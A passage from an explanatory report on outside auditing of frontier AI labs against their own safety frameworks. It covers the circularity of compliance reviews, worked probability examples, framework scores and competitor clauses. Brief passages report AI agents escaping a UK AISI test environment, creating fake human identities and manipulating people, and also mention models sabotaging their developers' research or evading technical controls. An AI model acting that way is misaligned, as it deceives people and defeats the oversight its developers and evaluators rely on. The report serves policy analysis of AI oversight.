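# Auditing frontier AI labs against their own safety frameworks: the circularity problem and how verifiers can gain leverage

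## Safety frameworks and the bodies that check them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company states which severe risks it assesses, what thresholds trigger action, and what action it then takes. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. The frameworks address extreme risks, such as a model helping a small group build a biological weapon, or quietly sabotaging the research of the company that trained it.

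The companies wrote these documents themselves, and at first hardly anyone else could tell whether they followed them. Outside bodies, here called verifiers, now do some of the checking. They include nonprofits, government institutes and at least one large consulting firm. A reader may learn a lot from a verifier's finding that a lab kept to its own rules, if the rules were demanding and the verifier saw the evidence. Otherwise, the reader may learn only that the lab published a report on time.

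### What a framework contains

In a safety framework, a company normally picks a few risk domains and sets a threshold in each, which is the level of capability at which it considers the danger serious. It commits to evaluations, which are the tests and other evidence it uses to judge how close a model is to a threshold, and to safeguards it will have in place when a model reaches one. The framework also covers governance, which includes who in the company makes these decisions, who is told about them and who may change the document.

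Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the ninth version since 2023, took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. One of its four thresholds concerns automated R&D, meaning AI that can do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development, energy or AI itself. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess than the other fields.

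Anthropic will treat the threshold as crossed if it determines that either of two conditions holds. The first is that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. The second is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress that probably comes from automated research. Anthropic quantifies this as progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and also twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, the effective scale of AI training grows 9-fold. A year at the doubled rate would bring two years' progress, so the effective scale would grow about 81-fold (9 × 9).

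Anthropic lists its plans alongside the threshold. It will keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. It will improve its internal red team, the staff who attack the company's own safeguards, until they find more ways past those safeguards than the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. It will also publish risk reports, which are written arguments about how much risk its current models pose, and have at least one outside party review them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is an employee, approve each report and decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The report then goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in who sits on the board. The officer is also responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation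 and application".

An outside verifier could check parts of this, such as whether the logs exist. But whether a doubling of progress is "substantially attributable" to automation is a matter of judgment, and Anthropic makes that judgment itself.

Alongside its own plans, Anthropic's policy lists stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company declines to commit to unilaterally. For automated R&D, the industry recommendation is to make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would get no significant help from the models in causing a catastrophe. A reviewer checking whether Anthropic had kept to its policy would mostly be checking the company's own plans.

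OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* arranges the same parts differently and has two levels of capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. The first Critical rating, for OpenAI's Astra model, came on September 1, 2026. In *Path to Astra*, the company announced that the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework it was applying, as Constantin (2026) had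 reported two weeks earlier in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### From a promise in Seoul to a legal duty

Safety frameworks became an industry norm through the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories came from places including the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe, a range the UK government called a world first. Each company that didn't already have a safety framework promised to publish one before the next summit, in France.

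AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, to explain how they would stay below them, and in the extreme "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They promised much less about outside checks. The last of the eight commitments is to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and others take part in assessing the risks of a company's models, the adequacy of its framework, and its adherence to that framework, so a company could comply by saying that none of them do.

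All of this was voluntary, but some laws now require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. California's SB 53 (2025) was the first such law in the United States. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law's logic as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have similar legal frameworks, and the European Union has a code of practice under its AI Act.

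As a result, a company may now have two frameworks, one for legal compliance and one that is voluntary. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its voluntary policy. Anyone who reports that a lab "complied with its framework" should say which one, because falling short of the compliance framework may break the law, while falling short of the voluntary one may only break a promise.

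### Testing, verifying, reviewing and judging

People use the word "audit" for at least four different activities. The clause on automated R&D helps to tell them apart.

Testing a model means measuring what it can do or tends to do. A tester might give the model research tasks and compare its work with that of human engineers. METR, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, published a summary of its own tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Such tests of a model do not show whether the company that developed it obeyed any rule.

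Verifying a claim means checking whether a particular statement is true. For instance, Anthropic promises to share each final risk report, unredacted, with at least 200 employees. Someone with access to the company's records could check whether it has done so without knowing anything about AI.

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a GovAI paper, defines a compliance review as an outside party's assessment of whether a company is following its safety framework. The paper weighs the gains (better compliance, some assurance for outsiders) against the cost, the risk of leaks and the possible damage to a company's reputation. The reviewer has a good deal to verify, but must also interpret the framework to settle what it requires. Anthropic promises to commission such a review about once a year and limits its focus to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".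 On automated R&D, then, the reviewer could ask whether the right people approved the risk report and whether Anthropic brought in outside experts when its policy required it. The policy requires them at least whenever a model has crossed the threshold and the public version of the report is too heavily redacted for outsiders to judge. The review would not seem to cover whether Anthropic was correct in thinking that its models had not crossed the threshold.

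The fourth activity is judging adequacy, meaning whether the framework would keep risk at an acceptable level if the company followed it. For example, would the logs expose an AI system that knew about them, and is a factor of five in cost the right place to draw the line? Even perfect compliance would not settle these questions. Outside reviewers have come closest to answering them in published reviews of the arguments in risk reports. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated R&D. The original version of the review found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

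The most developed proposal for outside checks combines several of these. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as work in which a third party, given "deep, secure access to non-public information", rigorously checks whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and how well its systems and practices measure up to the relevant standards. "Frontier" refers to general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Because the definition requires non-public access, probing a public chatbot does not count as auditing, however skilled the researcher.

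Brundage and colleagues use "standards" to mean three things: a company's own stated policies, the regulations that apply to it, and industry best practices. A compliance review uses only the first. The other two would let an auditor find fault with a company that had kept all its promises, provided they have some substance, and Brundage and colleagues concede that auditing needs "a meaningful set of safety and security standards". More than forty people put their names to the paper, some of them from organisations that do such auditing or hope to, so it is best read as a proposal by people who want auditing to happen.

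Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, doubts that the field is ready for audits. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardized claims about safety that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. If that is right, the field lacks verifiable claims as much as it lacks verifiers. The objection applies most strongly to claims about risk and less to a promise to send a report to 200 employees, which suggests that the promises that are easiest to audit may matter least.

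### Who the verifiers are

METR has the widest dealings with the labs of any verifier. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and has tested the systems OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor AI agents inside the company. The companies give it access and free use of their models, but much of its funding comes from elsewhere. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. In October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team employee-like access, which makes the team an embedded evaluator. By then, Anthropic and other companies had pledged in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

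OpenAI followed on November 16, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but points out that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Deep access also makes a verifier a target, because it holds a lab's secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

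The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government-funded body whose main role here is testing models. Brundage and colleagues credit it and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with finding safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. The testing itself can go wrong. During one of the institute's security evaluations in 2026, AI agents escaped their test environment, created fake human identities and used them to manipulate people, as Techdirt recounted in September.

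The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on how to audit frontier AI labs and which policies would encourage audits. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing* and a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 with $7.5 million. At the time, he said "We're a think tank" and that AVERI was not interested in conducting audits itself (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

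Brundage expected that work to go to accounting, assurance and testing firms, or to new companies. This began to happen in October 2026, when Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture and SecureBio among its evaluators. Commercial firms bring staff and experience of audit procedure, but they also tend to have other business with the companies they check. METR, a nonprofit funded mostly by donations, has less of that business.

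An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses or approves to assess AI developers. A lab that dislikes an ordinary contractor's findings can hire another one next year, whereas an IVO is also accountable to the government, which can revoke its licence if its checking is poor. Brundage and colleagues want a similar system for auditors in general, with an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

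## The argument that the check is circular

A lab passes a compliance review when its conduct matches a document it wrote itself. Critics call this circular. A company could promise only what it was going to do anyway, or drop a promise shortly before breaking it, and still pass. Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, makes this argument in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher agrees with advocates of auditing that companies shouldn't evaluate themselves, but thinks audits will not solve the problem "if the standards being audited against are hollow".

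The complaint covers several kinds of control, and they need different remedies.

### Five dependencies

An outside check can depend on the audited company in five ways:

1. The company writes the criteria. California's SB 53, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes, does not specify which standards or methods go into a framework.
2. The company can revise the criteria. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds, as Gallagher recounts.
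3. The company interprets the criteria in doubtful cases. OpenAI defended one disputed release by calling the wording of its own framework "ambiguous".
4. The company supplies the evidence. In the most basic audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, the auditor works partly from the company's own written statements about how it trained its models.
5. The company chooses and pays the auditor. When METR investigated a hack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, it needed about $400,000 worth of AI use, and OpenAI covered the bill, according to Semafor.

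Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the other four. Under the leading proposals for independent verification organizations, the company no longer sets the criteria, because the government sets the safety outcomes. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the model, describes the builder, the tester and the standard-setter as three separate entities. But developers would typically still select and pay the bodies that certify them, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out. An auditor who wants to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient, whoever wrote the rules. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* warns that the pressure could be even stronger on small auditors, for whom one such client is a larger share of revenue.

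Reformers could just as easily change who pays the auditor and leave the criteria alone. A government could appoint and pay an auditor who then checks, completely independently, whether a lab followed a framework that requires very little. An embedded evaluator could read all of the company's logs and still have to accept its interpretation of an unclear clause. Even if a neutral arbiter settled what the clause means, the company could then rewrite it.

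Companies have good reasons to keep some of this control. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews* suggests that they be selective about what they share with a reviewer, because leaked details could expose weaknesses in their security. But a company that follows this advice still decides which evidence the reviewer sees.

Outside criteria may not be fully independent either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, points out that the field lacks agreed evaluation methods even for cyber and biological capabilities. The proposal leaves the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop them later with the firms it would be measuring. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece by a member of Fathom, calls independent verification a "crash test" of the product,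 as opposed to an audit of whether a lab kept its word. Such a test has the same problem, because it is useful only if people agree on how to run it.

### How much a clean finding says about safety

An invented example shows what an outsider learns from an otherwise perfect compliance review when the company controls the criteria. Suppose half of all frameworks are adequate and half are weak. Because adequate frameworks are demanding, labs comply with them only 60% of the time, compared with 95% for weak ones. A model is safe with probability 95% if its lab has followed an adequate framework, and 60% in every other case, including when the lab has followed a weak one.

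With 1,000 labs and one model each, the numbers come out like this:

| | Adequate framework | Weak framework | All labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Labs that complied | 300 | 475 | 775 |
| Safe models among these | 285 | 285 | 570 |
| Labs that did not comply | 200 | 25 | 225 |
| Safe models among these | 120 | 15 | 135 |

Before any audit, a given model has a 70.5% chance of being safe (570 + 135 = 705 out of 1,000). If an auditor who never makes mistakes reports that the lab complied with its framework in full, the lab must be one of the 775 in the second row. Of those labs, 570 have safe models, so the audit raises the chance of safety by three percentage points, to 73.5%.

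The gain is small because the finding is evidence both for and against safety. It rules out the possibility that the lab had good rules and ignored them. But labs with weak rules pass more often, so a pass is also evidence that the rules are weak. Of the 775 labs that complied, only 300 have adequate frameworks, so the chance that this lab's framework is adequate has fallen from 50% to 39%. If it had stayed at 50%, the chance of safety would have risen seven points, to 77.5%. The drop cancels four of those points.

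If the auditor also confirms that the framework is adequate, the lab must be one of the 300, and its model has a 95% chance of being safe. Confirming adequacy without checking compliance would give 81% (405 safe models out of 500). So on these numbers an outsider learns more from an adequacy review alone than from a compliance review alone, although the compliance review is probably easier to carry out.

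How much a clean finding raises the chance of safety depends heavily on how common adequate frameworks are. The chance would rise from 78.9% to 89.8% if nine in ten frameworks were adequate, but only from 62.1% to 62.3% if one in ten were. A reader with no view about the quality of frameworks therefore can't say how much a clean finding should reassure them.

The example also shows why fixing one dependency isn't enough. Suppose the auditor sees only the evidence the company selects, and so passes half of the labs that did not comply. A lab that passes now has a 71.8% chance of being safe, barely above the starting figure. Having someone independent confirm that the framework is adequate raises the chance to 86%, still well short of 95%, because 100 of the 400 labs that pass with adequate frameworks haven't followed them.

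### What a compliance review can still catch

In the example, finding that a lab broke its own rules lowers the chance of safety from 70.5% to 60%, a change more than three times as large as the one after a pass. Even a review against criteria the lab wrote itself can therefore reveal problems that outsiders would not otherwise learn about.

Reviews may also change what labs do, which the calculation so far leaves out. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews* cites research from other fields in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and sometimes told reviewers about problems they hadn't shared with senior management. Whether this carries over to AI labs is uncertain, and the paper also predicts that some employees will keep quiet because they fear retaliation or stand to gain from a launch. If, for example, the prospect of a review raised compliance with adequate frameworks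 from 60% to 80%, the share of safe models would rise from 70.5% to 74%, whether or not anyone outside the lab read the auditor's report.

Outside checks also benefit competitors. Some companies define the risk they will accept partly by what other companies have already deployed. If an outsider can confirm that a rival is keeping its promises, a company has less reason to suspect that it is falling behind by keeping its own.

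All of this requires commitments specific enough to violate. xAI's framework set a numerical limit on how often a model could lie in a particular test, so Gallagher could point to a released model that exceeded it (xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a coding model). OpenAI's first framework, by contrast, described its own risk thresholds as "speculative". A reviewer can spend a long time working out what such wording requires, or report that compliance is impossible to determine. Reporting this seems better than charitably passing the lab, since it at least shows readers where the framework has no definite requirement.

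Written criteria also make later weakening visible. Under SB 53, a company that changes its framework has to publish the new version, so anyone can compare the two. Much of Gallagher's case against the labs rests on such comparisons, and a lab with no published framework would have been harder to criticize.

This only partly answers the worry about revision, because publishing a change does not prevent it. Companies can also redact what they publish if they justify it on grounds such as trade secrets or public safety, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. If a company reinterprets a clause without rewriting it, comparing versions of the text would not reveal the change.

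### Who should write the criteria

The best case for letting companies write the criteria is that they know the most and others may get the criteria wrong. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma for policymakers, who risk entrenching ineffective policies if they act early and leaving society exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 responds by relying for now on the companies, which hold much of the expertise, and using the evidence they disclose to inform better rules later. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law on similar grounds, arguing that the field has no agreed standards on dangerous behaviour for a legislature to adopt.

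Dean Ball, a policy analyst who was the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan and now works at OpenAI, told 80,000 Hours that the big concern was that "we'll lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law review article, goes further and defends letting courts develop most of the rules case by case. It lists regulatory capture and biased enforcement among the hidden drawbacks of legislating early.

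SB 1047, a Californian bill from 2024, shows how quickly a rule can become outdated. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, on the theory that training compute roughly indicated how dangerous a model might be. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That same month OpenAI released o1, which became much better at mathematics and coding by reasoning at length before it answered, and a far smaller version called o1-mini. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) judges that the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, even though the model could outperform many frontier models at both. The paper adds that no one has found a property of models that works better than compute as a trigger for regulation, and that the public will have to rely on developers for much of its knowledge about risk for the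 foreseeable future, which it concedes may be disturbing.

This is strong evidence against writing technical thresholds into statute, but much weaker evidence for leaving the criteria to the companies, because bodies other than legislatures and labs could set them. Under Ball's own proposal, as *Liability for misuse of models* summarizes it, a government commission would license private bodies that have demonstrated their independence from industry. Those bodies would publish technical standards and, about once a year, audit the developers that opted in. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to be able to define the metrics and criteria themselves instead of validating an approach the company has already picked.

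The argument also depends on companies having more complete expertise than they do. Brundage and colleagues distinguish two weaknesses in self-assessment: developers have limited ability to predict how their systems will cause harm in the outside world, and they have commercial reasons to decide that a model is ready. Expertise helps with the first problem but may make the second worse, because the people who know a model best also know which tests it would pass.

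Outsiders can already write some criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. These criteria for how a company manages risk would not settle how capable an AI researcher has to be before it is dangerous, and practices from nuclear power may transfer badly to a technology that changes every few months. Still, they show that an outsider can judge a framework without first solving the measurement problems that trouble lawmakers.

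Outsiders can also use the companies' knowledge without giving them the final say. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) describes an established approach, management-based regulation, in which firms assess their own risks and write their own plans, which a government or third-party certifier may have to approve. *Tactics for Internal Compliance* (2020) discusses a similar arrangement inside large organizations. When the centre sets only abstract principles and local units write the concrete rules, the centre can't easily tell whether anyone is complying with the principles. One remedy is for the centre to review and approve the local rules before they take effect. Another is to write detailed rules centrally and revise them often with the people who apply them. According to *Auditing of AI* (2024), workplace safety auditors check what a business does against both what it says it does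 and what the law requires.

Rules that companies write could also become entrenched. Legislation increasingly draws on the existing frameworks, so a poor practice that several labs share could become the legal norm without any legislator choosing it. It seems sensible for labs to draft the parts that depend on knowledge only they have, such as how to test for a new capability, and for someone else to be able to reject the draft.

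### Penalties can reward vaguer promises

Once a company faces a penalty for breaking rules it wrote itself, it can reduce its exposure by behaving better or by promising less, and promising less is usually easier.

Suppose, in the invented example, that a government starts to fine labs for breaching their frameworks. Compliance with adequate frameworks rises from 60% to 80%, but some labs respond by loosening their rules, and the share of adequate frameworks falls from 50% to 30%. The policy appears to succeed because overall compliance rises from 77.5% to 90.5%, but the share of safe models falls from 70.5% to 68.4%. With 80% compliance with adequate frameworks, more than 37.5% of frameworks would have to remain adequate for the policy to increase the share of safe models. In the original example, 200 of the 225 labs that broke their rules had adequate frameworks, so the fines would fall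 mostly on labs that had set themselves a high standard.

It is hard to say how strong this incentive is in practice. Gallagher notes that Anthropic's compliance framework is thinner than its voluntary policy, and takes this as a sign that companies will respond to binding law by committing to as little as possible. But this is only one company, and Gallagher is inferring its motive. The fines are at most $1 million per violation, which is small for a company like OpenAI, valued at $730 billion. Lawsuits may matter more. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews* notes that a review could help establish negligence if it showed that a company knew of a potential harm and did not respond appropriately. SB 53 offsets this a little by exempting statements about risk that a company makes reasonably and in good faith.

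Companies can face this kind of pressure even without fines. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could have forced a slowdown while competitors kept going. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. But his account suggests that the five dependencies, although separable, affect one another, because a company that holds itself to strict criteria has more to gain from interpreting them generously, and later from revising them. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a related danger in laws that would apply only to models with known dangerous properties, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

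The incentive objection also creates a problem for the usual advice on making frameworks easier to audit. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews* recommends replacing optional wording, such as Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input", with stated conditions under which the company will do so. This would make a reviewer's job much easier, but it would also turn a sentence the company can't breach into one it can, which gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to object.

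This is a reason to count vague or missing commitments against a company, as well as broken ones. The law could set minimum contents for safety frameworks, or the reviewer could report what is missing. Either way, a company could no longer protect itself by promising less. Broken promises should still be penalized, because ignoring them would remove the pressure to comply without improving the rules.

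### The version that survives

The circularity argument doesn't show that compliance reviews are worthless. In the example, a clean finding still raises the chance of safety, and a finding of a breach lowers it considerably. The prospect of a review may also improve conduct before the review starts. The argument also doesn't show that governments should write the technical rules, and the history of SB 1047 is a warning against that.

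A narrower version of the argument holds up. A clean compliance finding is good evidence of safety only if someone other than the lab has judged the framework adequate. Without that judgment, the finding mainly shows that the lab did what it chose to promise, and even this becomes doubtful if the lab also interpreted the promises, selected the evidence or could replace the reviewer. Penalties make the adequacy judgment more important, because they give labs a reason to promise less. The compliance reviews Anthropic has promised are worth having, but a clean result by itself would correspond to the 73.5% in the example, not the 95%.

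## What public documents show about the frameworks and compliance with them

AI companies publish their safety frameworks and reports on individual models. A patient reader can compare the two and judge the frameworks without the companies' permission. Researchers have used these documents to score the frameworks and to test how many of the companies' claims an outsider could check. A watchdog group has used them to accuse four leading companies of evading, ignoring or rewriting their own rules.

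### Scores for twelve frameworks

In the December 2025 study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, six researchers from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored each of the twelve frameworks on the 65 criteria and published their reasoning for all 780 scores. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the matter, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. The criteria form four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and sets limits, how it reduces them, and who decides and who checks. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than optional ones ("we may consider").

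Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median score was 18%.

The marks are low partly because the researchers chose an aspirational standard, based on industries that have had decades to develop their practices. A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies have already promised. An imaginary framework that matched the best mark any company earned on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying their competitors' text. It would score only 39% on risk analysis, where the researchers suspect that good methods may not exist yet.

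Some of the gaps would limit what any auditor could conclude. No company states what probability of catastrophe it would find unacceptable. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but attaches no probability to it. No company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse either, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick the model. If a company reports that its remaining risk is "acceptable", an auditor has nothing to compare the risk with.

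The study also marked what companies promise about audits. Eight of them earned something for outside review:

| Company | Overall score | Outside review | Internal audit | What the company offers on outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 24% | 90% | 25% | Annual audits of compliance with its framework |
| Anthropic | 34% | 75% | 25% | Roughly annual reviews of procedural compliance |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | 0% | Outside checks of security and safeguards, but not of adherence to its framework |
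| Cohere | 8% | 25% | 0% | Outside attempts to break into its systems and misuse its models |
| Microsoft | 18% | 10% | 50% | A remark on the value of outside review |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 10% | Possible use of outside experts |
| Meta | 21% | 10% | 0% | Possible use of outside experts |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 10% | Possible use of outside experts, with some detail on their access |

G42's first place calls for some caution. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The marks also depend on whether a company makes a promise, not on how good the promise is, so a company could score well on outside review and then hire an auditor with little expertise or independence. The study adds that companies behind the frontier may promise more because they face less pressure to deliver.

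Anthropic lost marks because its reviewers check procedures, not whether the safeguards work. G42's audits also check compliance, though it promises to seek expert advice on its assessments of capabilities and safeguards as well. So even the two strongest commitments would mostly produce findings of compliance, which are of little use unless someone has separately judged the framework.

All twelve companies scored zero on another criterion, a promise to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. This may be the most important gap for readers of an audit report, who need to know whether the company could have removed unfavorable findings.

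Rankings like these depend heavily on what the researchers count. This study puts Meta one point above Google DeepMind, but another rating, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The SaferAI researchers say they scored only the text of the frameworks, where Meta is more explicit, while other ratings also count things like safety research and reports on individual models.

### How many claims an outsider can check

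Companies also make claims about the models they have already built. A company might report that a model refused 99% of dangerous requests. To check this, an outsider would need to know which requests the company used, what it counted as a refusal and which version of the model it tested.

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 such claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. The claims concerned performance and reliability as well as safety. Chaudhury scored each with a six-part rubric for whether a reader could validate the claim using only the information released with it. Thirteen of the 61 (21%) passed. The usual problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to what the developer had used to run the evaluation.

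This is a small proof of concept that uses its author's own rubric, and a claim that fails may still be true. But the reasons for failure are useful because they call for different remedies. Companies could easily fix ambiguous wording and incomplete procedures by writing more carefully. Lack of access is harder to fix. A company can't sensibly publish its full set of test questions about biological weapons, so someone has to check those results in private.

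### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a GovAI policy brief, finds some version of this idea at six of the thirteen organisations that had published frameworks by October 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

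OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer has a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. It promises to do so only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, to announce the change, and to remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's then-current policy had a similar clause, and said the company would also press for regulation in the United States. Meta builds the comparison into its threshold, which a model crosses only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Microsoft and Amazon just measure how much a model adds to what people can already do with other tools, which might include a competitor's models.

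There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If criminals can already use an equally capable model without safeguards, a second company may achieve little by restricting its own model, and it loses customers by doing so.

But to rely on this argument, a company has to establish three things, and Williams and colleagues doubt that it can establish any of them well. First, it has to know that the competitor's model is as capable as its own, although companies struggle to measure the capabilities of even their own models. Second, it has to know that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, although competitors keep many of theirs confidential. Third, it has to show that relaxing its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. Relaxing them would raise the total risk if harm grows with the number of people using unsafe models, or if someone can combine two models to do what neither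 could do alone.

Small increases in risk also add up. Suppose six companies relax their safeguards one after another, and each raises total risk by 5%, which it considers too small to matter. Total risk ends up 34% higher (1.05⁶ ≈ 1.34), even though no company has broken its framework.

Compliance with these clauses would be especially hard for a reviewer to check. They let company A relax its safeguards depending on how good company B's are, but a reviewer hired by A has no access to B. The reviewer would have to rely on A's estimate of its competitor or on B's own publicity.

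Even specialists working from the same texts can disagree about what a framework says. According to Williams and colleagues, Google DeepMind first wrote in February 2025 that adopting its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds no such provision in the February version and dates it to the next one, in September.

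### Changes since the studies

Several of the texts have changed since the researchers read them. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which also contained the competitor clause that GovAI analysed. The company replaced that version with version 3.0 in February 2026 and has revised the policy several times since. The current policy goes further in the same direction as the clause by separating Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

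OpenAI's 33% is for the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. Constantin reported that when OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, it said the document, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal purposes, OpenAI writes that its risk assessment "may take place throughout a model’s lifecycle". Because "may" doesn't commit the company to doing so, a reviewer would find it hard to show a breach.

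xAI and Google DeepMind changed their frameworks while the SaferAI researchers were still scoring them, which let the researchers measure the effect. In February 2025 xAI had committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August it had replaced this with a statement that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, and this too became a "may".

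Google DeepMind removed specific numbers and names from its framework in the September version. Its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had been a substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", over the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new threshold is relative to "historical rates", with no figure. The company had also named three internal councils that could take part in its decisions, and an auditor could have asked one of them for its minutes, but the new version replaces them with an "appropriate governance function".

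*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* does not accuse either company of lowering its standards. A company may learn that its first attempt was badly calibrated, or tidy its public text while strengthening its private practices. But neither company published a clear justification for its changes, so outsiders can't tell which of these happened. Anthropic explained its much larger change at length, which shows that companies can do this.

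### OpenAI and the phrase "in conjunction with"

The Midas Project, the watchdog group Gallagher writes for, has compiled the four best-known accusations that a company evaded or abandoned its framework. The group campaigns for stricter rules, so its account is closer to advocacy than to a neutral survey. Readers can check the first accusation in detail against OpenAI's own documents.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity, and the rating was partly a precaution. In the model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI explained that it could not rule out that the model could automate cyberattacks from beginning to end.

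According to a table in the Preparedness Framework, this rating requires OpenAI to have, among other things, safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". These protect against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions while OpenAI's staff use it widely. The table attaches no further condition, but the next column describes the risk that a model's ability to get past OpenAI's technical controls, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, might undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

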